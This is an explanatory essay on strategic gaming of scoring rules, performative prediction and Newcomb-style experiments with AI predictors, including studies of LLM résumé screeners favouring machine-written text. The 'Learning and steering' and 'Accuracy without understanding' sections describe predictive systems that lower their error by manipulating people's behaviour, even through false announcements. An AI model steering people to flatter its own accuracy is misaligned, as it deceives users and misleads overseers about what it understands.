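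The insurance company could use this result by scoring a practice call with an angry customer as well as the recorded answers. If it scores only the answers, applicants will rehearse stories. A rehearsed story improves only the answer score, while learning to be patient may improve both. The company would still need to know how quickly applicants can fake a good performance on each.

A rule can also encourage people to act in ways that harm themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on software that assesses the risk to children in a family. If the software counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing against them, parents may avoid help they need for fear of looking dangerous. Avoiding that help makes no child safer, and all the harm falls on the family.

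### Should the rule be public?

There is a strong case for secrecy. If applicants don't know how the lender calculates scores, they can't set out to raise them, and the lender can leave the cut-off at 60. Qualified applicants then spend nothing on gaining points, and nobody is disadvantaged by a higher cost per point.

But Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy will last, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that when a rule is only partly secret, insiders benefit. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, which left authors outside the groups without those tips.

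Secrecy can also harm applicants by making them guess the cut-off. Suppose they know how to raise their scores but think the cut-off is equally likely to be 60 or 70. Reaching 70 is worth only 0.5 to someone who already has 60. An applicant at 66 spends 0.4 to get there, which is wasted if the cut-off is 60. An applicant at 62 would have to spend 0.8, so he stays where he is. If the cut-off is 70, he loses a loan he deserved and would have spent 0.8 to get had he known the cut-off.

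How much a designer loses by publishing a rule depends largely on what the rule measures. A teacher whose marks satisfy Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition can announce the weights, since students who chase marks will study. A school that counts books can't, because people can just buy more of them. Hardt and colleagues designed algorithms for finding public rules that stay close to the best possible accuracy even when people game them, provided the cost of gaming has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

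The lender can also check applicants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that the standard model omits audit risk. In the loan example, suppose the lender sets the cut-off at 65, investigates half of those who reach it, and refuses anyone it finds to have a true score below 60. Gaming then succeeds only half the time, so an unqualified applicant will spend at most 0.5, which buys too few points to reach 65. Qualified applicants would pass an audit, and those in both groups can afford the 5 points or fewer that they need. Every decision is correct, but the high-cost group still pays more and the lender must pay for the investigations.

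### Do people behave as the model assumes?

The model assumes that people know the rule, respond to it optimally and have settled goals. Job applicants usually don't know the rule, since they often act on mistaken beliefs about what AI rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who understand neither the classifier nor how their own features affect one another, and notes that behavioural biases can distort their beliefs about the rule.

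Applicants' ignorance of the rule does more damage than a small error in a formula would suggest. The lender's move to a cut-off of 70 works only if qualified applicants hear about it and raise their scores. If they don't, the lender refuses every qualified applicant who scores from 60 up to 70, and the strict rule does the most harm to people who never thought of gaming it. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally, and suggest raising a cut-off gradually as applicants learn how the rule works.

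University applicants offer some evidence on whether people choose the best response. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025, most applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme explicitly banned this. AI improved the writing, but the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than comparable applicants without them. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written.

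This looks like a misjudgement, though perhaps not for every applicant. An AI-written essay saves hours, and someone applying to ten programmes could reasonably accept slightly worse odds at each. The comparison is also observational, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, better prose did not bring the better chance of admission that an applicant who knew only that the programme valued good writing might have expected.

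People's goals are also less settled than the model requires. Cen and colleagues point out that people using a recommender system want accurate recommendations, whereas a loan applicant wants approval whether or not she deserves it. Some of their respondents kept several accounts for different moods. A single fixed payoff describes a loan applicant fairly well, but is much less suited to someone who wants dance music on Friday and something quiet on Sunday.

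### Writing for a language model

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applications, and applicants use the models to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a screening model favours its own prose. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, leaving the rest unchanged. A model then compared its own summary of a candidate with the human-written one and picked the one it judged stronger.

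The larger models overwhelmingly chose their own summaries over the human-written ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, these models chose their own 67 to 82 percentage points more often. A gap of 82 points means choosing its own summary about 91% of the time. Such adjustments can miss real differences in quality, so the researchers also asked people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this check still favoured their own summaries where people had preferred the human-written ones, although only three people judged each set of 30 pairs.

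The results don't clearly show that an applicant should find out which model the employer uses. When choosing between its own summaries and DeepSeek-V3's, GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's more often. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise reports a preference for particular models' writing that is independent of candidate quality. It is safer to infer that these screeners favour some machine-written prose over human prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar preference outside hiring. Human readers saw little difference in quality between human-written and AI-written stories, while a language model strongly favoured the AI-written ones, even though the stories weren't labelled.

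Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates whose summaries came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written ones. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. These figures come from summaries alone and from models that have since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to anyone's actual chances of getting a job. But they suggest that applicants could benefit from spending a few minutes with a chatbot.

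The preference for machine-written text may be part of a wider sensitivity to presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote up the same qualifications in different ways and gave them to six open language-model screeners. They found that a screener could be good at picking out stronger candidates and still change its decisions when only the presentation changed. An employer who checks only whether good candidates tend to score well could therefore miss how much applicants gain from rewording their resumes.

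Employers can reduce the reward for machine-written prose without raising the standard for everyone. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, its preference for its own summaries fell from 82 points to 61. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two small models with little preference for their own summaries cut it to 30. This doesn't prove that the panel chose better candidates, since choosing at random would remove the preference entirely.

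A human often reads applications after the software does, and the prose that gets a résumé past a language model may put off a manager who reacts to AI writing as the admissions officers did. If an applicant writes every word herself, the software may reject her before a manager who would have liked her application sees it. She is in much the same position as the high-cost borrowers, whether she avoids chatbots on principle, can't afford a good one or is obeying a ban. Xu and colleagues warn that the favoured style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, and retraining screeners on the resulting applications could strengthen the effect.

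## What happens when a system learns from people who have adapted to it?

When an employer retrains its screening model on applications people wrote for the previous version, it is using data that the previous version influenced. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the same problem for economic forecasting, arguing that accurate forecasts were impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its survey of the modern mathematics of this problem with his argument.

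In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. He illustrated it with a parable about the Last National Bank, which was sound until a rumour of insolvency spread in 1932 and depositors ruined it by withdrawing their money. He noted that nothing similar happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

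The believer also ends up with evidence that he was right. Merton gave the example of white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Unions and many employers had shut these workers out of other jobs, so thousands of them took work at firms whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as proof of their belief. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers.

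*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds two conditions. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must be wrong about what caused the outcome. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they all know that this is the reason, so driving on the left isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy by Biggs's definition.

A false belief about interview software could become true in the same way. Suppose the insurance company's software at first treats a story about a frightened customer and a story about a spreadsheet alike. The best-prepared applicants hear that computers favour figures and switch to stories about spreadsheets. Managers hire many of them because they are well prepared. When the company retrains the software on its record of successful applicants, spreadsheet stories are correlated with success, so the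 new version rewards them. Applicants will conclude that the rumour was right all along, and the company may too.

A forecast can also make itself false, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to that road and make it busy.

### Can a published forecast come true?

A forecaster can try to allow for people's reactions, but they will react to the corrected forecast too, and then to the correction of that. This regress seemed to rule out accurate public forecasts until Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing in the same year about elections, found a way around it. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if

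R(p) = p.

They showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At p = 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. As p rises from 0 to 1, R(p) − p therefore goes from zero or more to zero or less, and because it never jumps, it must equal zero somewhere.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share p of drivers will take a certain bridge, and drivers dislike crowds so much that the share who take it is 1 − p. If the service forecasts 20%, then 80% of drivers take the bridge, whereas a forecast of 50% comes true.

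The theorem doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will reach the right number by correcting her mistakes. If the service replaces its forecast of 20% with the 80% it has just observed, 20% of drivers take the bridge, and the forecasts can keep alternating between the two numbers forever. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood the theorem as describing a series of corrected forecasts that closes in on the truth.

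If drivers' reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose all drivers avoid the bridge when the service forecasts 50% or more and take it when the forecast is lower. A forecast of 49% fills the bridge and a forecast of 50% empties it, so every forecast is wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reaction as a toy example and shows that a forecaster who keeps learning from the last outcome will alternate between 100% and 0%. The least bad forecast is 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points.

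Real drivers have different tolerances for traffic, so a crowd of them probably reacts more smoothly than this. But continuity is an idealisation, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) offered a refutation of Simon's proof. Uncertainty adds another difficulty. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

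### Retraining on people's reactions

Developers usually train a predictive model by choosing the settings θ that give the lowest average loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) on a body of data. The standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this with D(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes once a model with settings θ is in use. They call a prediction performative if it alters what it predicts. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which people spend effort or money to change their features. In another, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model rates her as risky, and the extra interest makes her more likely to default.

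Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining. In the model, each new version is the best fit to the data that the last version brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

If this process settles down, it does so at a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the behaviour it itself brings about:

θ_stable = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_stable).

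A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once people have reacted to it:

θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A test for stability compares models while holding people's behaviour fixed, but finding the optimum requires judging each model on how people would behave in response to it.

Suppose an electricity company's app asks customers to switch off their air conditioning on a hot evening, and announces a probability q that a customer will comply. People are more willing to comply if they think others will, and the share who comply is 0.4 + 0.5q. The app starts by announcing 0, and 40% comply. The company retrains the app on that result, so next time it announces 0.4, and 60% comply. The next announcements are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and they eventually settle at 0.8, where the prediction is correct because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

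Now measure the loss by squared error, counting compliance as 1 and refusal as 0. With an announcement of 0.8, the expected error is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

If the app announces 1 instead, 90% of users comply. This prediction is exactly right for them and completely wrong for the other 10%, so the expected error is 0.10. The expected error for any announcement q is 0.4 − 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1. The optimal announcement is therefore 1, even though the stable one is 0.8.

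It may seem odd that a false announcement beats a true one. If s is the share who comply, the expected error has two parts:

error = s(1 − s) + (s − q)².

The first part of the error measures how unpredictable people are, which is highest when half of them comply and zero when everybody does the same thing. The second part measures how far the announcement misses the true share. At q = 0.8 the parts are 0.16 and 0, and at q = 1 they are 0.09 and 0.01, so the total falls from 0.16 to 0.10. The app's announcement becomes slightly less accurate, but its customers become much more predictable. A system that minimises error can therefore do better by making people more predictable.

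### When retraining settles, and where

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The constant γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Roughly, people have to react mildly enough that each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before.

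In the electricity example, ε is 0.5 because compliance shifts by half as much as the announcement, and γ and β are both 2 for squared error. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is one half here. The announcements started 0.8 away from that point, then were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 away. On the bridge where the share of drivers is 1 − p, ε is 1, so the condition fails and the forecasts never settle unless the first one is right.

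Companies can, however, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. In the bridge example, if 80% of drivers came in one round and 20% in another, pooling the two rounds gives a forecast of 50%, and 50% of drivers then come.

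These results depend on assumptions about how people react. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, they had to assume how borrowers would change their features in response. The condition describes what will happen if people react mildly, but an employer would still have to find out how strongly its applicants react.

A stable model may also perform poorly. The gap between the stable and optimal models shrinks as people's reactions weaken, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with stronger reactions, retraining can settle on the worst model available. Suppose electricity customers care more about what others do, and the share who comply is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the share the app announces. Retraining still converges, now on 0.5, where half of customers comply and the expected error is 0.25. If the app announced 1, 90% would comply, and if it announced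 0, 10% would. The expected error would be 0.10 in both cases, and any announcement other than 0.5 would have an error below 0.25.

Because 0 and 1 tie on squared error, an evening when nearly everyone ignores the appeal scores as well as one when nearly everyone helps. An electricity company would prefer the second, but it would have to build that preference into the loss function.

The company could easily miss all this. It can test for stability by retraining the model and seeing whether anything changes, but it can't tell from its records whether a different announcement would do better, because they contain only people's reactions to announcements it has made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

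Changing how we score forecasts doesn't remove the problem. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every such rule there are cases in which only one forecast would come true but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true.

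### Learning and steering

There are thus two ways to become better at prediction. A company can learn, by fitting its model more closely to how people behave now, or it can steer, by changing their behaviour into something its model predicts well. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two with an identity:

error after people react = error on people as they are now + change in error caused by their reaction.

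The first version of the electricity app announces 0.8 to customers, 80% of whom comply, and its error is 0.16. If compliance stayed at 80%, announcing 1 would raise the error to 0.20, so learning gives the company no reason to switch. But announcing 1 raises compliance to 90%, which lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.10, so all of the improvement over the present 0.16 comes from steering.

Ordinary retraining would never find this, since it stops at 0.8. The company would have to predict how customers react to different announcements, or try several on random groups and keep the one with the lowest error. Nobody at the company would need to intend manipulation, since an engineer who ran the trial would just see that one version was more accurate.

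Video platforms could steer creators as well as viewers. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform might reward creators for consistency, because the audience for a consistent channel is easier to predict. A creator who expects this will stop making the occasional experimental video before the platform has ranked any of her videos lower. The platform's predictions then improve partly because her videos vary less.

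How much a company can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power, P, and define it as

P = the largest value, over all the actions f open to the company, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is what person u's data look like now and z_f(u) is what they would look like if the company did f. If the electricity app can announce any number it likes, its most disruptive option is to announce 0, which would cut compliance from 80% to 40%. As long as nobody reacts in the opposite direction, 40% of customers change their behaviour and P is 0.4. If a regulator allowed only announcements from 0.7 to 0.9, compliance could move by at most 5 percentage points and P would be 0.05.

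Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power can't do much better than it would with ordinary learning. They also used a model based on strategic classification to work out where this power comes from. In the model, a person will go to only as much trouble to adapt as the service is worth to her beyond her next best option, so good alternatives limit a company's power and a monopoly has the most. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people pick the better offer, each firm's power can fall to zero.

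Competition may protect job applicants less than this suggests, since rival employers may all use the same interview software. In another of the models, many small competing firms end up near the kind of stable point that retraining finds, while firms that collude have the combined power of a monopoly and can steer people. A supplier shared by rival employers could be in much the same position as a monopolist, even though the employers haven't colluded.

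### Measuring the power in the field

Performative power is the effect of an action on behaviour, so researchers can measure it without knowing a company's aims or market share. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured it for online search with a browser extension that rearranged people's search results at random in the background, as if the search engine had updated its algorithm, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google over its comparison-shopping service.

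The design is strong because the rearrangements were random and people were doing their own searches. Hardt and colleagues also show how to calculate a minimum for a platform's power from earlier studies of how much more people click on whatever comes first. The calculation assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does.

However, the extension measured how searchers respond to the arrangement of results in front of them, and clicking on the top result involves no anticipation. Because no shop knew about the rearrangements, the extension couldn't show how shops rewrite their pages when they expect the search engine to favour certain words. The closest evidence on anticipatory adaptation is still Cen and colleagues' music experiment, which had no feedback loop because the songs came at random.

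More recent work has mostly extended the theory or organised it for practical use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that organisations place each model on a grid by how strongly it can change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be. An electricity appeal might score high on strength and low on seriousness. Hiring software could score high on both, but an organisation would need field measurements to know.

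### Accuracy without understanding

When the electricity app switched from 0.8 to 1, its error fell by more than a third, even though it had no new information about its customers and its announcement had become less true. Anyone who saw only the two error figures would probably conclude, wrongly, that the company understood people better. Merton's believers made the same mistake when they took the outcome as proof of their belief.

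This differs from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) acknowledges the connection but denies that the field merely repackages the law. The app illustrates why, because its predictions get better as people adapt, whereas Goodhart's law would lead a company to expect that they would get worse and that it would notice.

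Calibration offers no guarantee either. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the things given a probability of 70% happen. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who can choose at random between forecasts can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly people react. In the earlier example, the drivers all take the bridge when the forecast is below 50% and all avoid it otherwise. The service can announce 49% on a random half of the days and 50% on the rest. The bridge is then full half the time, which matches the average forecast of 49.5% almost exactly.

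Yet these forecasts are useless if taken at face value, because a full bridge and an empty one follow announcements that are nearly the same. Perdomo showed that predictions can pass a very wide range of calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in what happens. (Anyone who spotted the trick could predict the traffic perfectly, since 49% means that the bridge will be full.)

A company can also steer the people it measures toward its predictions while those predictions become less accurate for everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model trained on an app's existing users will predict potential users when both groups react to it. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true and the wider population does the opposite. Suppose existing electricity customers comply at the rate 0.4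 + 0.5q, as before, but newcomers resent being told what they will do and comply at the rate 0.9 − 0.5q. Raising the announcement q from 0.8 to 1 cuts the error on existing customers from 0.16 to 0.10 but increases the error on newcomers from 0.34 to 0.60.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that changing the world through predictions trades off against learning from it. They also find that retraining a model on data it has distorted can improve the guarantees on how well it will generalise, so learning from people who have adapted isn't always harmful. They illustrate their results with real data on job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions.

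A fall in accuracy can also make a system look worse than it is. If a school predicts that a pupil will drop out, gives her extra teaching and she stays, the prediction was wrong but may have been well informed. Perdomo points out that people often make social predictions in order to change the outcome, as when they predict poverty to relieve it. People may also welcome being steered. Most customers would probably prefer 90% compliance to a power cut, though some might object to the company using a false announcement to get it.

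A company can measure how much of an improvement in its forecasts comes from steering people by using private forecasts, which Grunberg and Modigliani contrasted with public ones. It could announce 0.8 to one random group of customers and 1 to another, then score a forecast of 1 against both. The error is 0.20 in the first group, which hasn't heard that forecast, and 0.10 in the second, which has. The difference is the effect of announcing it. This works only if the groups don't influence each other, which is doubtful when people comply because their neighbours do. The insurance company would find the test even harder to run, because it would need a group of applicants with no beliefs about what interview software rewards.

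## Can the knowledge of being predicted change a choice?

People often know that a system has predicted what they will do but not what it predicted, unlike customers who hear an electricity company's forecast. If the prediction has already had its effect, adapting to it looks pointless. A job applicant, for example, can't change the score that software gave her last week by telling a different story now. Yet in experiments many people in this position give up money, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether that is a mistake.

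### Newcomb's problem

The puzzle comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box and left it empty if it expected her to take both, and nobody can change the contents now.

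Most people who take only the opaque box find a million dollars in it, and most who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, which seems a good reason to take one box. But the million is already either there or not when a person chooses, so taking both boxes brings her $1,000 more in either case, which seems an equally good reason to take both.

The first argument treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Evidential decision theory makes this a general rule: value each option by what you should expect to get, given that you have chosen it. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever option she takes, the values in dollars are

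one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's reliability, R, is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. At R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. If s is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box has an expected value of s × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of s × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Her choice can't affect s, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however accurate the predictor is.

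The dispute is still open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with causal theory and recommends taking both boxes against any predictor that could be built today. Such a predictor might beat chance by sorting people into categories and looking up what each category usually does. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts. Someone deliberating couldn't then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and if she were the simulation, her choice would determine whether the million went into the box. He thinks even causal theory recommends taking one box in that case.

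Neal also points out that the evidential argument works only if nothing a person knows about herself reveals the prediction. Suppose a contestant is a philosophy student, the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty. Taking only that box would then get her nothing and taking both would get her $1,000, so she should take both under either theory.

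### A dollar for certain

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, that turned the puzzle into an experiment with an AI as the predictor. In the basic game, Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already settled.

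| | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Half of the 200 players in the first study believed that a cartoon robot, whose eyes followed their cursor, had predicted their choice. The other half believed that a random wheel had decided what was in Box B. The payoffs were the same, but 41% of the AI group gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% of the wheel group.

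The difference was bigger in the second study, which had 601 participants. With a random generator, 15.3% gave up the dollar. With an AI, 45% did so without prior contact with it, and 42% did so after exchanging messages with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to make people feel understood and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. Talking to the chatbot made no measurable difference, so being told that an AI had predicted their choice seems to have been enough to change what people did.

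Pooling both studies, Naito and Shirado calculated that AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. (The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who kept it.) That figure is an average, as the odds roughly doubled in the first study and quadrupled in the second.

They also write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That seems too high, since many people also left the dollar when a wheel or a random generator was in charge. The AI raised the share who left it by 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second. Their estimate that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% has a similar problem. It compares the AI groups with imaginary players who all take both boxes, so it includes losses that would have occurred without any AI.

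No AI predicted anything in these studies. In the first, the program assumed that everyone would take one box, so each person who did so earned $3 instead of $4. The lack of real predictions is not a serious flaw in a study of anticipation, since people act on what they believe the system has done. But the results can't show how people would respond to a predictor whose record they could check.

### The two-thirds threshold

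Naito and Shirado think that the AI moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. This can be checked against what participants believed. Let p be the probability that the AI predicts a participant's choice correctly. If she reasons evidentially, the two options are worth

one box: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

both boxes: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p.

Taking one box is better when 3p > 4 − 3p, or when p is above two-thirds. This threshold is much higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the uncertain prize is only three times the certain one, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is a thousand times the certain one. The researchers chose a small prize so that they could pay it.

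In the second study, participants estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice if they played 100 times, after choosing but before seeing what they had won. Those who had no contact with the AI gave an average of 62.1%, those who had chatted with it gave 62.9%, and those with the random generator said about 50%. At 62%, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14, so a participant with average beliefs who reasoned evidentially should have taken both.

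The researchers found no significant difference between one-boxers and two-boxers in how accurate they said the AI was. This is evidence against the possibility that the one-boxers were a minority with great faith in the AI, hidden by the average. The researchers conclude that believing in the AI isn't enough to make people one-box, and that people also need what they call internal coherence, meaning that they expect to do what they had anticipated doing. Someone who thinks she can still change her mind after the AI has made its prediction will take both boxes, however accurate she thinks the AI is.

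This is plausible, but the researchers inferred coherence by fitting a model to the choices instead of measuring it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups. The probability that coherence was higher in the AI groups was 82.6%, which the researchers accept isn't decisive. Coherence also can't justify one-boxing for someone whose estimate, p, is below two-thirds, because their equations require p to be above that even for a perfectly coherent person.

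One defence of their account is that people choose somewhat erratically and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. By evidential reasoning, one-boxing costs $1 when p is 50% but only 28 cents when p is 62%, so even a modest belief in the AI could lead to more one-boxing, and the model allows for this.

The other defence concerns the survey question, which asked only how often the AI would predict the choice that the participant had made. Evidential reasoning also needs its accuracy for the choice she rejected. If the AI is right about one-boxers with probability r₁ and about two-boxers with probability r₂, one box is better when

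r₁ + r₂ > 4/3.

A one-boxer who answered 62% would therefore have been consistent if she thought the AI was right about two-boxers at least 72% of the time, but nobody asked her for that estimate. So the threshold doesn't refute the evidential account, but the reported beliefs give it little support, and many one-boxers were probably choosing on some other basis.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thought that many people would still take one. Participants in this study estimated the predictor's accuracy at about 62%, and more than 40% took one box, for a much less tempting prize.

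### Outwitting the predictor

One participant who took only Box B explained that they had assumed the AI was highly accurate and decided to "commit fully to Box B", which is almost exactly the evidential reasoning that philosophers describe. But of the six one-boxers whose comments Naito and Shirado print, three were trying to do the opposite of what they thought the AI expected. One of these three had chatted with the AI and took one box because they assumed it had noticed their dislike of risk and predicted that they would take both.

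If that guess was right, Box B was empty and the participant went home without a bonus. Like the philosophy student, someone who thinks she knows the prediction has neither an evidential nor a causal reason to take one box. These three people wanted to escape the prediction, and seem to have overlooked that the game pays nothing for taking one box when the AI predicted two. Six selected comments can't show how common this motive was, though it would fit rather well with a believed accuracy below two-thirds.

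Appetite for risk may also have influenced the choice. One-boxers were more willing to take risks than two-boxers, and giving up $1 for a chance of $3 looks like a gamble. One-boxers also scored higher on AI literacy, which counts against the idea that they didn't understand AI. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference.

Neal cites the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who discussed in 1992 how not knowing what is in the box can itself incline people to take only that box. Someone who doesn't consider the full box and the empty box separately may not notice that taking the dollar too would leave her a dollar better off in both cases. But people in the random groups faced the same uncertainty, so it better explains why some of them left the dollar than why people in the AI groups did so more often.

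### Interviews, coupons and freelance work

In the third study, 303 participants read three short stories that put the puzzle in everyday settings. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, and a rival now invites you to an interview. In another, a phone company has given a discount to customers it predicts will use little data, and you can claim a coupon for free data. In the last, a freelancing site gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts will apply for nothing else.

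Each participant read one story with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one with no predictor. The one-box choices were to decline the interview, refuse the coupon and apply only for the well-paid task. Participants made these choices in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor.

Human experts had a larger effect than AI (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032). Naito and Shirado accept that the influence isn't unique to AI, and compare it to that of oracles and diviners. Some of their participants objected to AI making such predictions, which may have weakened the AI's effect. The paid studies compared an AI only with random devices, so they can't show whether a human predictor would have led more people than the AI did to give up a real dollar.

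These stories are weaker evidence than the paid game. Participants received the same fee whatever they answered, and they lost no money by refusing an imaginary coupon. The versions without a predictor also left out other information. In the interview story, the version without a predictor didn't mention that the company prefers candidates who aren't interviewing elsewhere. A participant who did learn this might decline the rival's interview out of loyalty, or in case the company found out.

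Some participants also seem to have ignored the statement that the decision was final. One was certain that the AI "will screen me out" for trying to get both tasks. This person expected the application itself to cause the rejection, so causal reasoning would lead them to apply for only one task. Doubt about whether the decision was final could also have affected the paid game, although participants there had to pass a comprehension check first.

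### Five rounds with the same prediction

In the fourth study, 201 people played the paid game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. Unknown to them, the AI always predicted one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. The share taking one box stayed roughly level in the first group but fell to 30.6% by the last round in the second.

The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first group to 59.2% in the second, even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, like those that forecasts can produce in whole populations, but there is a simpler explanation. People in the second group found Box B empty in every round, whatever they did, so they earned nothing by taking only Box B and $1 by taking both. Anyone who noticed would switch to taking both, just as they would if a faulty machine always left the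 box empty. The prediction did influence people's choices, but perhaps only by removing the $3 from Box B.

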